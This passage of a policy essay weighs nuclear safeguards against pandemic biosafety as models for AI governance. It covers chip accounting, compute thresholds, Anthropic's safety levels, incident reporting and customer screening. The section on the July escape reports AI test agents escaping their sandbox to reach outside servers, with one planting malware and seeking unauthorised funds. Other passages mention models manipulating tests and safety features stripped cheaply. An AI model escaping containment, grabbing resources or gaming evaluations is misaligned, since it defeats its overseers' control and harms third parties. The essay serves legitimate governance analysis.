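The method works best for things that people can count. Uranium reaches most power stations in fuel assemblies, each with its own number. At those stations the gap should be exactly zero, and the IAEA investigates if it isn't. Plants that handle uranium or plutonium as powder, liquid or gas almost never have a gap of zero, because some of the material sticks in the pipes and every measurement has an error.

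The error in nuclear material accounts can be large. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 0.2 per cent at an enrichment plant and 1 per cent at a plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel. If a separation plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium in a year, 1 per cent is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's reckoning. A thief could take a little each month and keep the total loss within the expected error. To make this harder, inspectors close the accounts more often and add up the discrepancies over several periods.

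Inspectors try not to miss a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, which the IAEA defines as roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, including processing losses. The IAEA also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a bomb, assuming it had already built and tested everything else.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts |
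|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kilograms | 7 to 10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kilograms of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days |
| Plutonium as a pure oxide | 8 kilograms | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kilograms | 1 to 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kilograms of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 3 to 12 months |

These times determine how quickly inspectors need to notice a theft. The IAEA's traditional goals were to detect a loss of separated plutonium within a month, of spent fuel within three months and of low-enriched uranium within a year. A month is longer than the 7 to 10 days needed to convert plutonium metal, so inspectors could meet the plutonium goal and still be too late.

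The numbers are partly a matter of convention. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group proposed them in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements. The Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kilograms of plutonium, but the IAEA has been able to keep using 8 kilograms for almost half a century because a bomb-maker needs about as much plutonium now as in 1977.

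The accounts work because whoever takes plutonium leaves the owner short, which a thief who copies a model's weights does not.

### The sites that the accounts left out

Accounts cover only what a state declares. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews the record of nuclear inspections. Baker, who did most of the work as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team, found no case in which a state had tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a site under full safeguards. But inspectors missed secret facilities that Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built. Some of Iraq's were next to buildings that inspectors visited, and the world learned how close Iraq had come to a bomb only after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

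According to Baker, the negotiators who designed full safeguards expected national intelligence agencies to find secret sites, and expected governments to refuse to let inspectors go wherever they liked. After Iraq, the IAEA began testing dust and soil for traces of nuclear work. Its members also agreed in 1997 on a model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places, including some undeclared ones. Baker knows of no major failure under the stronger rules, but only Iran has seriously tested them, and inspectors still depend on tips from intelligence agencies to know where to look.

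Many states have kept to the older rules. NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that 182 states had full safeguards agreements that year, and 137 of them had also accepted an Additional Protocol. The IAEA could conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of the 137. For another 61, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared.

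Chip inspectors could likewise check every registered data centre and miss an unregistered one. To find it, they would have to rely on satellites, purchase records, employees and spies.

### Counting chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Girish Sastry and 18 others, compares the inputs an AI developer needs. It rates each on how easily governments can detect it, measure it and keep it from others, and on how few suppliers it has. Compute scores high on all four. Algorithms score low on how easily governments can detect them and keep them from others, because anyone can copy a published method. Trained models score low on detection and measurement.

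Chips are also like plutonium in that when one person is using a chip's full capacity, nobody else can use it. Large numbers of chips are conspicuous too. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres in 2023 had a capacity above 100 megawatts, the size probably used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Satellites can find most sites that large, though a state might put one underground or inside a factory.

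Baker worked out how chip accounts might operate, to show that they were possible, not to recommend them. Each state would make sure that every advanced AI chip had a unique number, report where the chips were, and keep them at declared sites except when moving them between sites. Inspectors would then look for each way a state could cheat.

| How a state might cheat | How inspectors could notice |
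|---|---|
| Report fewer chips than a factory makes | Put instruments on the machines, and compare output with purchases of materials |
| Build a secret factory | Use satellites and the sales records of companies that supply chipmakers |
| Move chips out of a declared data centre | Ask to see chips with particular numbers, picked at random, and install cameras |
| Hide extra chips in a declared data centre | Count the chips in server rooms, and compare the building with its plans |
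| Claim to have destroyed old chips | Watch the destruction, or require owners to store chips until they are obsolete |

Inspectors would not need to see every chip. Suppose that a data centre has declared 100,000 chips and its operator has secretly moved 1,000 of them. Each chip that the inspectors pick at random has a 99 per cent chance of being in place, so the chance that they miss the theft is:

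chance of missing it = 0.99^n, where n is the number of chips they check

With 300 checks, the inspectors would catch the operator about 95 per cent of the time. If the operator had moved only 100 chips, the same 300 checks would catch it about 26 per cent of the time, and the inspectors would need about 3,000 checks to reach 95 per cent. Random checks are poor at finding small thefts, but these matter less as long as a dangerous model takes tens of thousands of chips to train.

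In some ways chips would be easier to audit than plutonium. Like fuel assemblies, they are separate objects with serial numbers, so an inspector's count should match the records exactly. The IAEA warns that an operator could hide a shortage of nuclear material during an inspection by borrowing some from another site. Borrowed chips would have the wrong serial numbers, unless the operator had forged new ones.

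Baker also roughly estimated that inspecting the large data centres with advanced AI chips would probably cost about as much as nuclear safeguards, or less. The IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, and there were perhaps 100 to 1,000 large data centres when Baker wrote. Companies have built many more since, so the estimate is probably out of date, though the economy that would pay for the inspections has also grown.

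### Finding out what the chips are doing

Even with a perfect count, inspectors would not know what people were using the chips for. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. An operator could make plutonium by putting extra uranium in a declared reactor, without moving any of the declared fuel. A company could likewise carry out a secret training run on chips that were all accounted for.

Belfield describes a check he takes from the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit. An auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to chips chosen at random, and a chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing. Chips in a commercial data centre are supposed to be busy, so the auditor would also have to know what work the operator had declared and be able to verify it.

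Baker would build the checks into the chips, for instance as an activity log that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. Baker hopes AI checks could become about as manageable as nuclear ones if two conditions are met. Engineers must first develop ways to inspect the hardware at an acceptable cost without exposing private data or opening the chips to sabotage. Governments must also set up a limited system early, with powers they can extend when the politics allow.

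The early start matters because each of the strongest nuclear systems grew out of a weaker one. IAEA safeguards first covered research reactors, then all the declared sites in a country, and later undeclared sites. Baker notes that the IAEA could adopt some changes, such as new inspection equipment, by majority vote. Changes that needed approval from national parliaments took years longer, and some countries still have not accepted them.

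Nuclear history also shows how inspections can protect secrets. Under New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that came into force in 2011, the host country opened the front of a missile but put a soft cover over the warheads, so inspectors could count them without seeing how they were made.

Nuclear arms control is a better precedent for counting chips than for checking how they are used. Inspectors can count warheads that are under covers, but to find out whether a company is training a banned model, they have to learn something about the calculation. Baker accepts that nuclear arms control has no obvious equivalent, so optimism about verification depends mainly on engineers solving a problem that nuclear inspectors never faced.

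In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and several colleagues described six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. They cautioned that engineers had yet to build or thoroughly test many of the devices.

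Work from 2026 suggests that the politics may be harder than the engineering. Krawec gave chip inventories a low feasibility rating because no agency has the power to demand them. A later article in AI Frontiers proposes that, instead of relying on futuristic equipment, the United States and China give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. That would avoid the engineering problem, but companies and governments would have to show foreign auditors much of what they most want to hide.

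### How many chips a dangerous model needs

An inspector looking for a secret training run needs to know how large a theft of chips would matter, as the significant quantity does for plutonium. A simple calculation gives an answer for a run of 10^26 operations, the threshold for the strictest American rules:

chips needed = total operations ÷ (operations per chip per second × seconds)

An H100, an AI chip that Nvidia launched in 2022, can do at most 990 trillion operations a second. Training runs use only part of that because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Sastry and colleagues assume 30 per cent. At 40 per cent, a chip does about 4×10^14 operations a second, or 3.1×10^21 in 90 days, so a run of 10^26 operations in that time needs about 32,000 chips.

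Hiding a project of that size would be hard. Including the rest of the servers and the cooling, 32,000 of these chips use roughly 45 megawatts, as much as a town. The chips are also expensive. Sastry and colleagues wrote that renting enough compute for 10^26 operations would cost at least $100 million, but their assumptions of 30 per cent use and $5.60 an hour per chip give about $520 million. The lower figure matches the cost of training GPT-4, which took about a fifth as many operations.

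A cheat could trade chips for time, using 64,000 chips for 45 days or 16,000 for 180. Inspectors would therefore have to limit chip-days, of which this run needs about 2.9 million. They would also have to visit often enough to catch a run before it finished. Monthly visits would give them two or three chances to catch a 90-day run.

The calculation goes out of date because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance with less compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models was halving about every eight months, a nearly threefold improvement each year. If efficiency tripled every year, the capability that took 32,000 chips would take about 1,200 after three years.

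Epoch's later estimate was about sixfold a year, which would leave only about 150 chips after three years. Both estimates are very uncertain. The range around the 2024 figure ran from a halving every five months to one every 14 months, and the slow end equals an improvement of about 1.8 times a year.

| Improvement each year | Chips after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
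| 1.8-fold | 18,000 | 9,900 | 5,500 |
| Threefold | 11,000 | 3,600 | 1,200 |
| Sixfold | 5,300 | 890 | 150 |

A group of 1,200 chips uses less than 2 megawatts, and 150 chips would fit in a few racks in an ordinary server room. Newer chips make the problem worse because doubling a chip's speed halves the number needed.

The estimates may exaggerate what a small group could do. Researchers need compute to discover better methods, so a team with 150 chips would depend on others publishing them or spies stealing them. The largest developers have become more secretive about how they train their models, which may slow the spread of these methods. Progress could also be slower on the skills that governments worry about than on general language tests.

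Sastry and colleagues accept that efficiency gains make any fixed level of capability harder to control each year, but argue that the best developers use the same gains to build better models, with more compute than before. As long as larger runs keep producing better models, a few companies with huge data centres will make the most capable ones, and governments can regulate those companies through their chips. Like Belfield's plan, the argument depends on frontier training staying at a few large sites.

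Whether this reply is good enough depends on what a government fears. If the United States is worried that China will overtake it, it needs to watch the largest projects, and chips are a good guide to those. If it is worried about a terrorist group getting help with a virus, the danger begins once a model reaches some fixed level of skill, even if better models exist elsewhere.

### How fast models spread

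People can also get a capable model without training one, and so without any training chips, by downloading open weights. In October 2025 Epoch estimated that open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. Two months later the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated the gap at four to eight months. Both estimates are about a year old, and the gap depends on which tests researchers choose. Even so, open-weight models have tended to follow much sooner than the three years in the worked example.

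Chips spread as well, though more slowly. Governments keep no register of advanced AI chips comparable to the IAEA's accounts, so estimates of smuggling are rough. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted chips into China during 2024, with 140,000 the most likely figure. In December 2025 American prosecutors said they had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Sastry and colleagues add that buyers can avoid the controls by using weaker chips that the rules don't cover or by renting chips in other countries. If 140,000 is right, in 2024 smugglers moved more than four times the number of chips in the worked example, although chips scattered among many buyers can't easily train one large model.

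Nuclear weapons have spread far more slowly. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States, and China tested one after 19 years. Baker counts ten states that have acquired nuclear weapons, including South Africa, which gave them up. Seven states pursued them as non-nuclear members of the NPT, and none succeeded while still a member. North Korea built its bomb after announcing its withdrawal.

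The comparison is not quite fair, since an old AI model becomes less useful to a competing government much faster than an old bomb does. But last year's model may still be adequate for a criminal.

### Compute thresholds in law

Several laws already use training compute to decide which developers must meet extra requirements. These laws don't provide for chip inspectors, and rely largely on developers to calculate how much compute they have used.

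| Law | Training compute | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | Notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | More than 10^26 operations | Publish information about new models and report critical safety incidents; developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework |
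| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | More than 10^26 operations | Publish a safety framework and report incidents, for large developers |

President Biden's 2023 order also set its limit at 10^26 operations for most models, and at 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data. Sastry and colleagues support the lower limit with the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can and took fewer than 10^23 operations to train. The laws in the table have no separate limit for biology, so a specialised model could become dangerous well below their limits.

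A threshold on training compute also does little to track what people do with a model later. Sastry and colleagues describe how researchers removed the safety features of Llama 2 Chat, one of Meta's open-weight models, with $200 and a single chip. California counts the compute a developer uses to fine-tune its own model, but that would not cover an outsider who spends $200 to modify it. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally counts as its provider only if the changes take more than a third of the compute used to train the original, and removing safety features takes a tiny fraction of that.

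Another gap is that heavy use of a model at run time does not add to the operations that count towards a legal threshold. Since 2024 developers have released "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. These models often do better with more compute per question, so an owner of many chips can get more out of a model without training it further. The owner can also run thousands of copies at once.

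Measuring training compute would not detect a stolen copy of a model, because the thief does no training and never reports to a regulator, and the owner's figure remains correct. Sastry and colleagues point out that a copy can run on a fairly small amount of compute, so inspectors would struggle to find the machines running it. They see this as a reason to regulate models during development, before they can be stolen.

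### What a count could verify, and for how long

If governments let inspectors in and kept honest accounts, inspectors could count a country's declared chips and confirm that they were where it said they were. Combined with reports of how the chips were used, the count could also make it very hard to hide a frontier training run in a declared data centre. It would not show how capable the finished model was, so someone would have to test the model.

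The time for which a count could control a particular capability depends on how small a group of chips inspectors can reliably find. Suppose that they can find 1,000 chips but not fewer. The number of years before the capability in the worked example drops out of reach is:

years = log(32,000 ÷ 1,000) ÷ log(improvement each year)

If training efficiency improves threefold a year, inspectors would lose sight of a given level of capability a little over three years after developers first release models that reach it. This would take about two years at sixfold and nearly six at 1.8-fold. Developers began to release models trained with more than 10^26 operations in about 2025, so at the threefold rate inspectors would lose sight of that level of capability in about 2028. Governments could lower the legal threshold as efficiency improved, if they could agree to revise it in time. But a threshold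 low enough to cover groups of a few hundred chips would bring in universities and ordinary companies, and inspectors would have many more sites to visit.

An agency would probably take longer than that to become effective. IAEA members agreed on the model Additional Protocol six years after the discovery of Iraq's programme in 1991. More than a quarter of a century later, 45 of the 182 states with full safeguards agreements still hadn't brought an additional protocol into force. An AI agency founded in 2027 might begin inspections just as the first dangerous capabilities became too cheap to control, though it could still watch the largest projects.

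Sastry and colleagues expect many risky capabilities to end up on hardware that nobody can control. They advise governments to use large data centres, while those still have an advantage, to develop defences against what people will later do with smaller ones.

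## Does the pandemic model fit AI better than the nuclear one?

Chip inspectors would lose track of a dangerous AI capability once a few hundred chips were enough to reproduce it. Rules for infectious disease never relied on spotting large facilities, because a virus fits in a vial, can multiply, and may sit in the freezer of a university or drug company. Anyone persuaded by the case against the nuclear model might therefore reasonably consider the pandemic model next.

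Three parts of the pandemic model have AI versions: graded laboratory precautions, the duty to report outbreaks, and checks on people who order or create dangerous biological material.

### What the laboratory levels require

The US health department's emergency-preparedness office lists the requirements for each level in ASPR's *Biosafety Level Requirements*.

| Level | Organisms | Main precautions |
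|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not known to cause disease consistently in healthy adults | Gloves, coat and a sink; staff can work on an open bench |
| 2 | Moderate danger if someone inhales or swallows them or gets them on the skin | Restricted access, self-closing doors, and a ventilated cabinet for work that may splash or spray |
| 3 | May spread through the air and kill | All experiments in cabinets, two interlocked doors, air that flows inwards, medical monitoring of staff |
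| 4 | High risk of airborne infection with a life-threatening disease that has no vaccine or treatment | Separate building or isolated zone, sealed cabinets or air-supplied suits, a shower on the way out |

Each biosafety level adds to the precautions of the one below. The scientist in charge chooses the level together with the institution's biosafety staff and committee. They consider how the organism spreads, how small a dose can infect someone, what the experiment involves, and whether a vaccine or treatment exists.

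The level therefore applies to a piece of work, not to a pathogen. WHO (2021) built its revised laboratory manual on this idea and moved away from treating a pathogen's risk group as fixing the level. For example, staff can do a rapid COVID-19 test outside any laboratory, but growing the virus requires much stricter precautions.

CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, the U.S. national manual that describes the levels, is advisory, but funding conditions and other laws give it force. Institutions that take federal funds for research with engineered DNA must have a biosafety committee with at least two outside members. Any laboratory, public or private, that holds one of several dozen listed agents, such as the Ebola virus, must register with the government, put its staff through security checks and report any loss or release.

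### Anthropic's version

In its first policy, Anthropic (2023) assigned AI Safety Level 1 to systems that obviously posed no risk of catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess. Level 2 covered the best models of the day, which might give some information about biological weapons but too unreliably to be useful. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with search engines and textbooks, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and act without people. Before training such a model, Anthropic would need security good enough that criminals were unlikely to steal the weights. Before releasing it, Anthropic would need to have experts try hard to make it misbehave, and the experts would have to fail. Anthropic planned to define level 4 later.

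*Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023) described the structure as "if-then". If a model shows certain dangerous abilities, the company will not release it or train a stronger one until the safeguards are ready. Amodei thought AI needed this because its general progress is predictable but its particular skills are not. He compared AI to a car industry in which each new model might turn out to have a rocket boost.

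The analogy between AI safety levels and biosafety levels is weakest when it comes to identifying the hazard in advance. A virologist knows that a vial contains Ebola before opening it, but a developer has to build a model before testing what it can do. Anthropic acknowledged this difference in 2023, when it wrote that the highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that exist today, whereas its own higher levels covered systems that nobody had built.

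Biosafety does have a rule for agents whose danger is unknown. A table in CSUSB's *Summary of Recommended Biosafety Levels for Infectious Agents*, taken from an earlier edition of the American manual, puts close relatives of level 4 agents at level 4 until there are data to justify a change. Anthropic did something similar in May 2025, when it applied its level 3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, though it hadn't established that it did. But the laboratory rule assumes that close relatives behave alike, and developers build new AI models to do things their predecessors couldn't.

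A closer biological parallel is an experiment that might make a pathogen more dangerous. Nobody knows the result in advance, so reviewers have to set precautions for the worst plausible outcome. A developer that followed this practice would base the containment for a training run on what the model might be able to do, and relax it after testing.

Relaxing it safely would require good tests. Anthropic (2026), a history of the policy, includes the company's review of the first year. Some evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting the best out of a model, which can make it look weaker than it is. Anthropic thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. By February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that this was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence and that the assessments were more subjective than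 it would like.

### What Anthropic kept

Anthropic's safety levels came to resemble laboratory levels less, though not steadily. In October 2024 the company redefined a safety level as a set of safeguards instead of a class of models, which brought it closer to biosafety practice, where the level describes the precautions. In March 2025 the company dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before reaching the level below, because dangerous abilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

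The February 2026 rewrite went furthest. In the current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the levels remain only as names for the safeguards on existing models. The company found fixed lists of controls "overly rigid" for future models, and it now sets out what a developer should have to argue, for instance that small groups will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model.

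This change need not mean abandoning the biosafety model. The WHO made much the same move in 2021, and for much the same reason. Fixed lists fit some cases badly, and the people closest to the work can judge better. The two systems differ in who checks that judgement. A university scientist has to persuade a committee with outside members, and a funder may withdraw its money. Anthropic's safety officer and chief executive propose changes to the policy, and its board approves them after consulting the trust that oversees the company. Outside experts will review its risk reports and can publish their disagreements, but they cannot stop a release.

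The company also changed what it will do if its safeguards fall behind. In 2023 it committed to pausing the training of stronger models until the safeguards caught up. Under the 2026 policy it promises to delay a highly capable model only if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all of them have strong safety measures and it needs to match them. Otherwise it would "strongly consider" a pause. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace. It thinks the best answer is for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

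That is roughly how laboratories work. A level 4 laboratory does not lose business by taking precautions, because its competitors have to take them too. Anthropic copied the biosafety levels, but it had no power to create the institutions that make everyone follow them.

### The July escape and the scientists' letter

In July, OpenAI's test agents escaped their sandbox, the closed computing environment meant to contain them, and reached Hugging Face's servers. According to Biometric Update, the UN's scientific panel on AI called this one of the clearest real-world warnings yet of a path to losing control. That month, Anthropic also disclosed breaches during its own tests. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, one of the models put malware into a repository of shared software and also sought unauthorised access to funds.

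On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the well-known AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, published an open letter on containment. According to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet Until They Are Proven Safe*, they recommend that organisations developing or testing models capable of cyberattacks begin by "air gapping" them, or cutting them off from outside networks. They also want an international body to track containment failures and standardise methods that are safe enough to allow more access. Developers would have to report these failures to the body, which would eventually make them public.

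The air gap works like the laboratory rule for relatives of level 4 agents. It puts the burden of proof on whoever wants looser conditions, and it doesn't require anyone to predict what a model will do. The signatories also want research into making models behave predictably, but they don't want safety to depend on that research in the meantime.

Some of the evidence for the letter suggests ordinary security failures. The letter describes some of the incidents as an "irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* (Lowyat.NET). Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist who signed, told the broadcaster ABC that developers could have prevented some of the breaches by isolating the test environment and giving the systems fewer permissions, as Arab48 reported. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing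 Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He thinks the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures and not a danger to humanity's existence, according to *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, a Reuters report published by CNA.

LeCun may be right about the cause, but this does little to weaken the case for containment standards. Most laboratory accidents are also engineering failures or human mistakes, and laboratories still need rules. The SARS virus infected researchers in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing in 2003 and 2004, after the epidemic had ended. The Beijing infections spread outside the laboratory and killed a researcher's mother.

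A better objection is that an air-gapped model, which cannot reach the internet, can't do much of the work that customers pay for, and testers can't see how it behaves while doing that work. Biologists, by contrast, can learn most of what they need from a virus inside a sealed room. The letter accounts for this by calling for standards that would let models out of isolation under controlled conditions, but the Center for AI Safety expects robust containment to take years, while the models' abilities advance much faster.

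Containment also protects better against escape than against theft. An air gap would not stop an employee from walking out with a copy of the weights, and it is useless for a model that anyone can already download.

### Reporting an outbreak

The International Health Regulations give governments 24 hours to notify the WHO of any event that meets at least two of four criteria: it seriously affects public health, it is unusual or unexpected, there is a significant risk that it will spread to other countries, and there is a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade. Governments must report every case of a few diseases, including smallpox and new types of human influenza.

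The 24-hour deadline starts only once officials have made their assessment, which should take no more than 48 hours under the regulations. A government can therefore delay the deadline by not looking closely. The regulations provide no penalty for this, but if the WHO asks a government about an unofficial report, the government is supposed to respond within 24 hours.

COVID-19 tested both routes. China had not notified the WHO, but on 31 December 2019 the WHO's office in China found a statement about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health authority. The WHO asked for details on 1 January, and Chinese officials replied on 3 January, describing 44 patients. The information came late, but it might have come even later if the WHO had been required to wait for China to notify it.

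South Africa's scientists detected the omicron variant in November 2021, and the government promptly told the WHO, as the International Health Regulations require. Within days, dozens of countries had banned flights from southern Africa, against the WHO's advice. The regulations offer very little protection to governments that report quickly.

AI laws place the duty on companies, and they begin later in the course of an incident.

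| Scheme | Who reports to whom | Deadline | What they report |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Health Regulations | Governments to the WHO | 24 hours after assessment | Events that may become an international emergency |
| California's SB 53 | Developers to the state's emergency office | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are in imminent danger | Listed incidents, most of which involve death, injury or catastrophic harm |
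| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers to the state | 72 hours | Safety incidents |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developers to the European Commission's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Serious incidents |
| Scientists' letter | Developers to a new international body | None in its recommendations | Containment failures |

The EU's law itself only requires reports "without undue delay". The deadlines are in a code of practice that companies can sign to show that they comply. It allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

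The July escape would be an awkward case for the California law. Nobody died or was injured, so the provision on loss of control would not apply. Another provision covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this greatly increases the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could dispute whether the escape meets those conditions. The European category of a serious cybersecurity breach fits better, though it is less clear whether the duty covers an unreleased model. The case would be easier under the WHO's four questions, because the escape was unexpected and spread to another organisation's systems.

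An advantage of the outbreak model is that a cluster of strange cases is reason enough for officials to report, even if no one has died. A similar AI rule would cover near misses, including escapes that did no damage.

A shorter deadline would not have helped much in July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Any deadline that runs from the developer's discovery would have started four days after the disclosure. The WHO's power to follow up news from other sources would have been more useful, and none of the AI laws in the table gives an international body a similar power.

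Companies also have more reason to keep quiet than a doctor who sees a patient with an unusual pneumonia. A developer that reports an escape is admitting its own failure, which could bring lawsuits and scare off customers. To reduce this fear, California keeps the reports out of public records and publishes only anonymous annual summaries. The scientists want the reports published eventually, so that other laboratories can learn from the failures and hold companies to account. Walsh compares this to how the whole aviation industry studies each crash, and thinks countries can share reports without adopting the same regulations.

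Not everyone sees a need for a new body. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Reuters days before the letter appeared that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. In Washington, Jay Clayton's task force has made incident reporting a central priority, according to MeriTalk, and wants a process for companies and federal agencies to spot harms and coordinate their response. A national system could work well when an American company harms an American website, as in the Hugging Face attack, but agents tested in the United States have also reached a government site in Australia.

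### Screening customers

Companies that make DNA to order have checked their customers for almost two decades. When a researcher submits a DNA sequence, the company's software compares it with the sequences of dangerous organisms. If it finds a match, staff check who the customer is, where they work and why they want the DNA. They can refuse the order or tell the authorities. Several of the largest firms formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to apply common rules, and its members say they account for about 80 per cent of the world's capacity.

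AI companies have begun to do something similar. Biometric Update reports that OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Project Glasswing restrict the companies' most advanced cyber capabilities to users whose identity they have checked, and can withdraw access later. In 2024 Anthropic said it planned to vet partners who needed looser safeguards by judging their overall trustworthiness and whether their purpose was beneficial, which is roughly what a DNA company asks.

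The precedent is encouraging in one respect, because private companies set up screening themselves, for a cheap product with mostly harmless uses, and research continued. They have also been able to fix weaknesses in the screening. In 2025 a group led by Microsoft researchers showed that AI design tools could rewrite the sequences of toxins so that screening software missed many of them. Before publishing, the researchers helped the software's makers improve it, and the improved versions caught about 97 per cent of the sequences most likely to work as toxins.

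The record on enforcement is worse. In a test reported in 2024, three researchers connected with MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. American law does not require most companies to screen, so a company that screens carefully bears the cost and may lose customers to one that doesn't. The government tried to use its spending power instead. In a 2024 framework, it told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen, but President Trump ordered a revision in May 2025.

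Vetting for AI has the same weakness and some others. Each provider decides who counts as a trusted user. DNA companies can look for known dangerous sequences, but a defender and an attacker may send an AI model identical requests for help with code. Someone trying to avoid attention can split an order among several DNA companies, and can split a project among several AI models even more easily. A company may also be unable to check a basic fact about its users, such as nationality, as Anthropic found in June.

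Some laboratories already make short pieces of DNA on benchtop machines instead of ordering them from a seller, and governments worry that machines able to make longer pieces will follow. People can already download open-weight AI models without a seller vetting them, although companies that rent out the chips to run these models could vet their customers.

### Reviewing dangerous research

Review of experiments comes earlier than screening, before anyone has made anything dangerous. After the US government resumed funding in 2017 for work that could make pathogens more dangerous, the health department had a panel review proposals for such work before funding them. The panel saw only a handful in its first years, partly because the definition of the work it covered was narrow and funding agencies decided which projects to refer. A broader policy was about to take effect in May 2025 when Trump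 ordered its replacement. His order also asked officials for a plan for research that received no federal money, which the old rules had barely covered.

That gap matters more for AI than for biology. A university virologist usually needs a government grant, so officials can attach conditions to it. OpenAI and Anthropic raise their money from investors. Copying the review panel for AI would therefore require either a law that covers private work, as the rules for holding listed pathogens do, or a condition on something else that developers want from the government.

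Developers do seek out some review. They have given Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models, but this arrangement is fragile because a government can block it. CNA reports that the Trump administration had stopped American companies from giving this access, and lifted the block two days before the letter came out. Reviewers of biological experiments also have to decide whether a dangerous result should be published, and AI researchers will face the same question.

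### Owners, adaptation and vaccines

Critics of the pandemic model point out that natural pathogens have no owner. No company can be sued for a virus that passes from a bat to a farmer, which is why the health regulations put their duties on governments. A frontier model on its developer's servers is easier to govern than a virus because there is a company to regulate. Once the developer has published the weights, the model is much more like a virus in the wild, and officials can only find cases and limit the damage.

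Pathogens also don't adapt to oversight on purpose. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, but a microbe does not behave mildly in the laboratory because it has recognised an experiment. Anthropic's current policy accounts for the possibility that models will become increasingly able to detect and manipulate testing. That ability would undermine any system of safety levels that depended on test results. It would do less harm to air gaps or customer checks, which don't rely on the model's good behaviour. This is a reason to prefer the physical parts of biosafety to its system of graded levels.

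The lack of a vaccine is a harder objection to answer. Much of public health consists of slowing an outbreak until a vaccine or treatment arrives, and the biosafety level a laboratory needs depends partly on whether one exists. Software patches are a rough equivalent. A software maker can send one out in hours, though many organisations take months to install it. If an AI model helps someone make a biological weapon, people would need a vaccine against the pathogen itself. No defence against fraud or mass persuasion by AI works nearly as well as the measles vaccine.

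The nuclear model has most trouble with dangers that are cheap, easy to copy and largely in private hands, and defenders of the biosecurity comparison have a strong reply that their field already governs one. Anyone can download the genomes of many deadly viruses, and in 2002 scientists in New York State made poliovirus from a published sequence and mail-order DNA. Biosecurity has coped so far because turning a genome file into a virus still takes materials, equipment and a good deal of skill, and officials can put checks on those. Running an AI model takes only its weights and a computer. The counterpart of the DNA company would be the firm that hosts the model or rents out the chips, and for the smaller models that people run at home there may be no counterpart.

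On balance, the pandemic model fits private AI laboratories better than the nuclear one. Its rules assume that many institutions hold dangerous things for good reasons, that some will make mistakes, and that others need to hear about those mistakes quickly. Those are the main lessons of the July escape. Developers could adopt air gaps and near-miss reports without waiting for a treaty.

The pandemic model fits rival governments much worse. The Soviet Union ran its secret biological weapons programme while it belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. Laboratory biosafety levels would not have exposed the programme, because its scientists could follow every precaution and still be making weapons. An international registry of AI incidents would have the same limit, because China and the United States could both report their companies' accidents honestly while training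 military models in secret.

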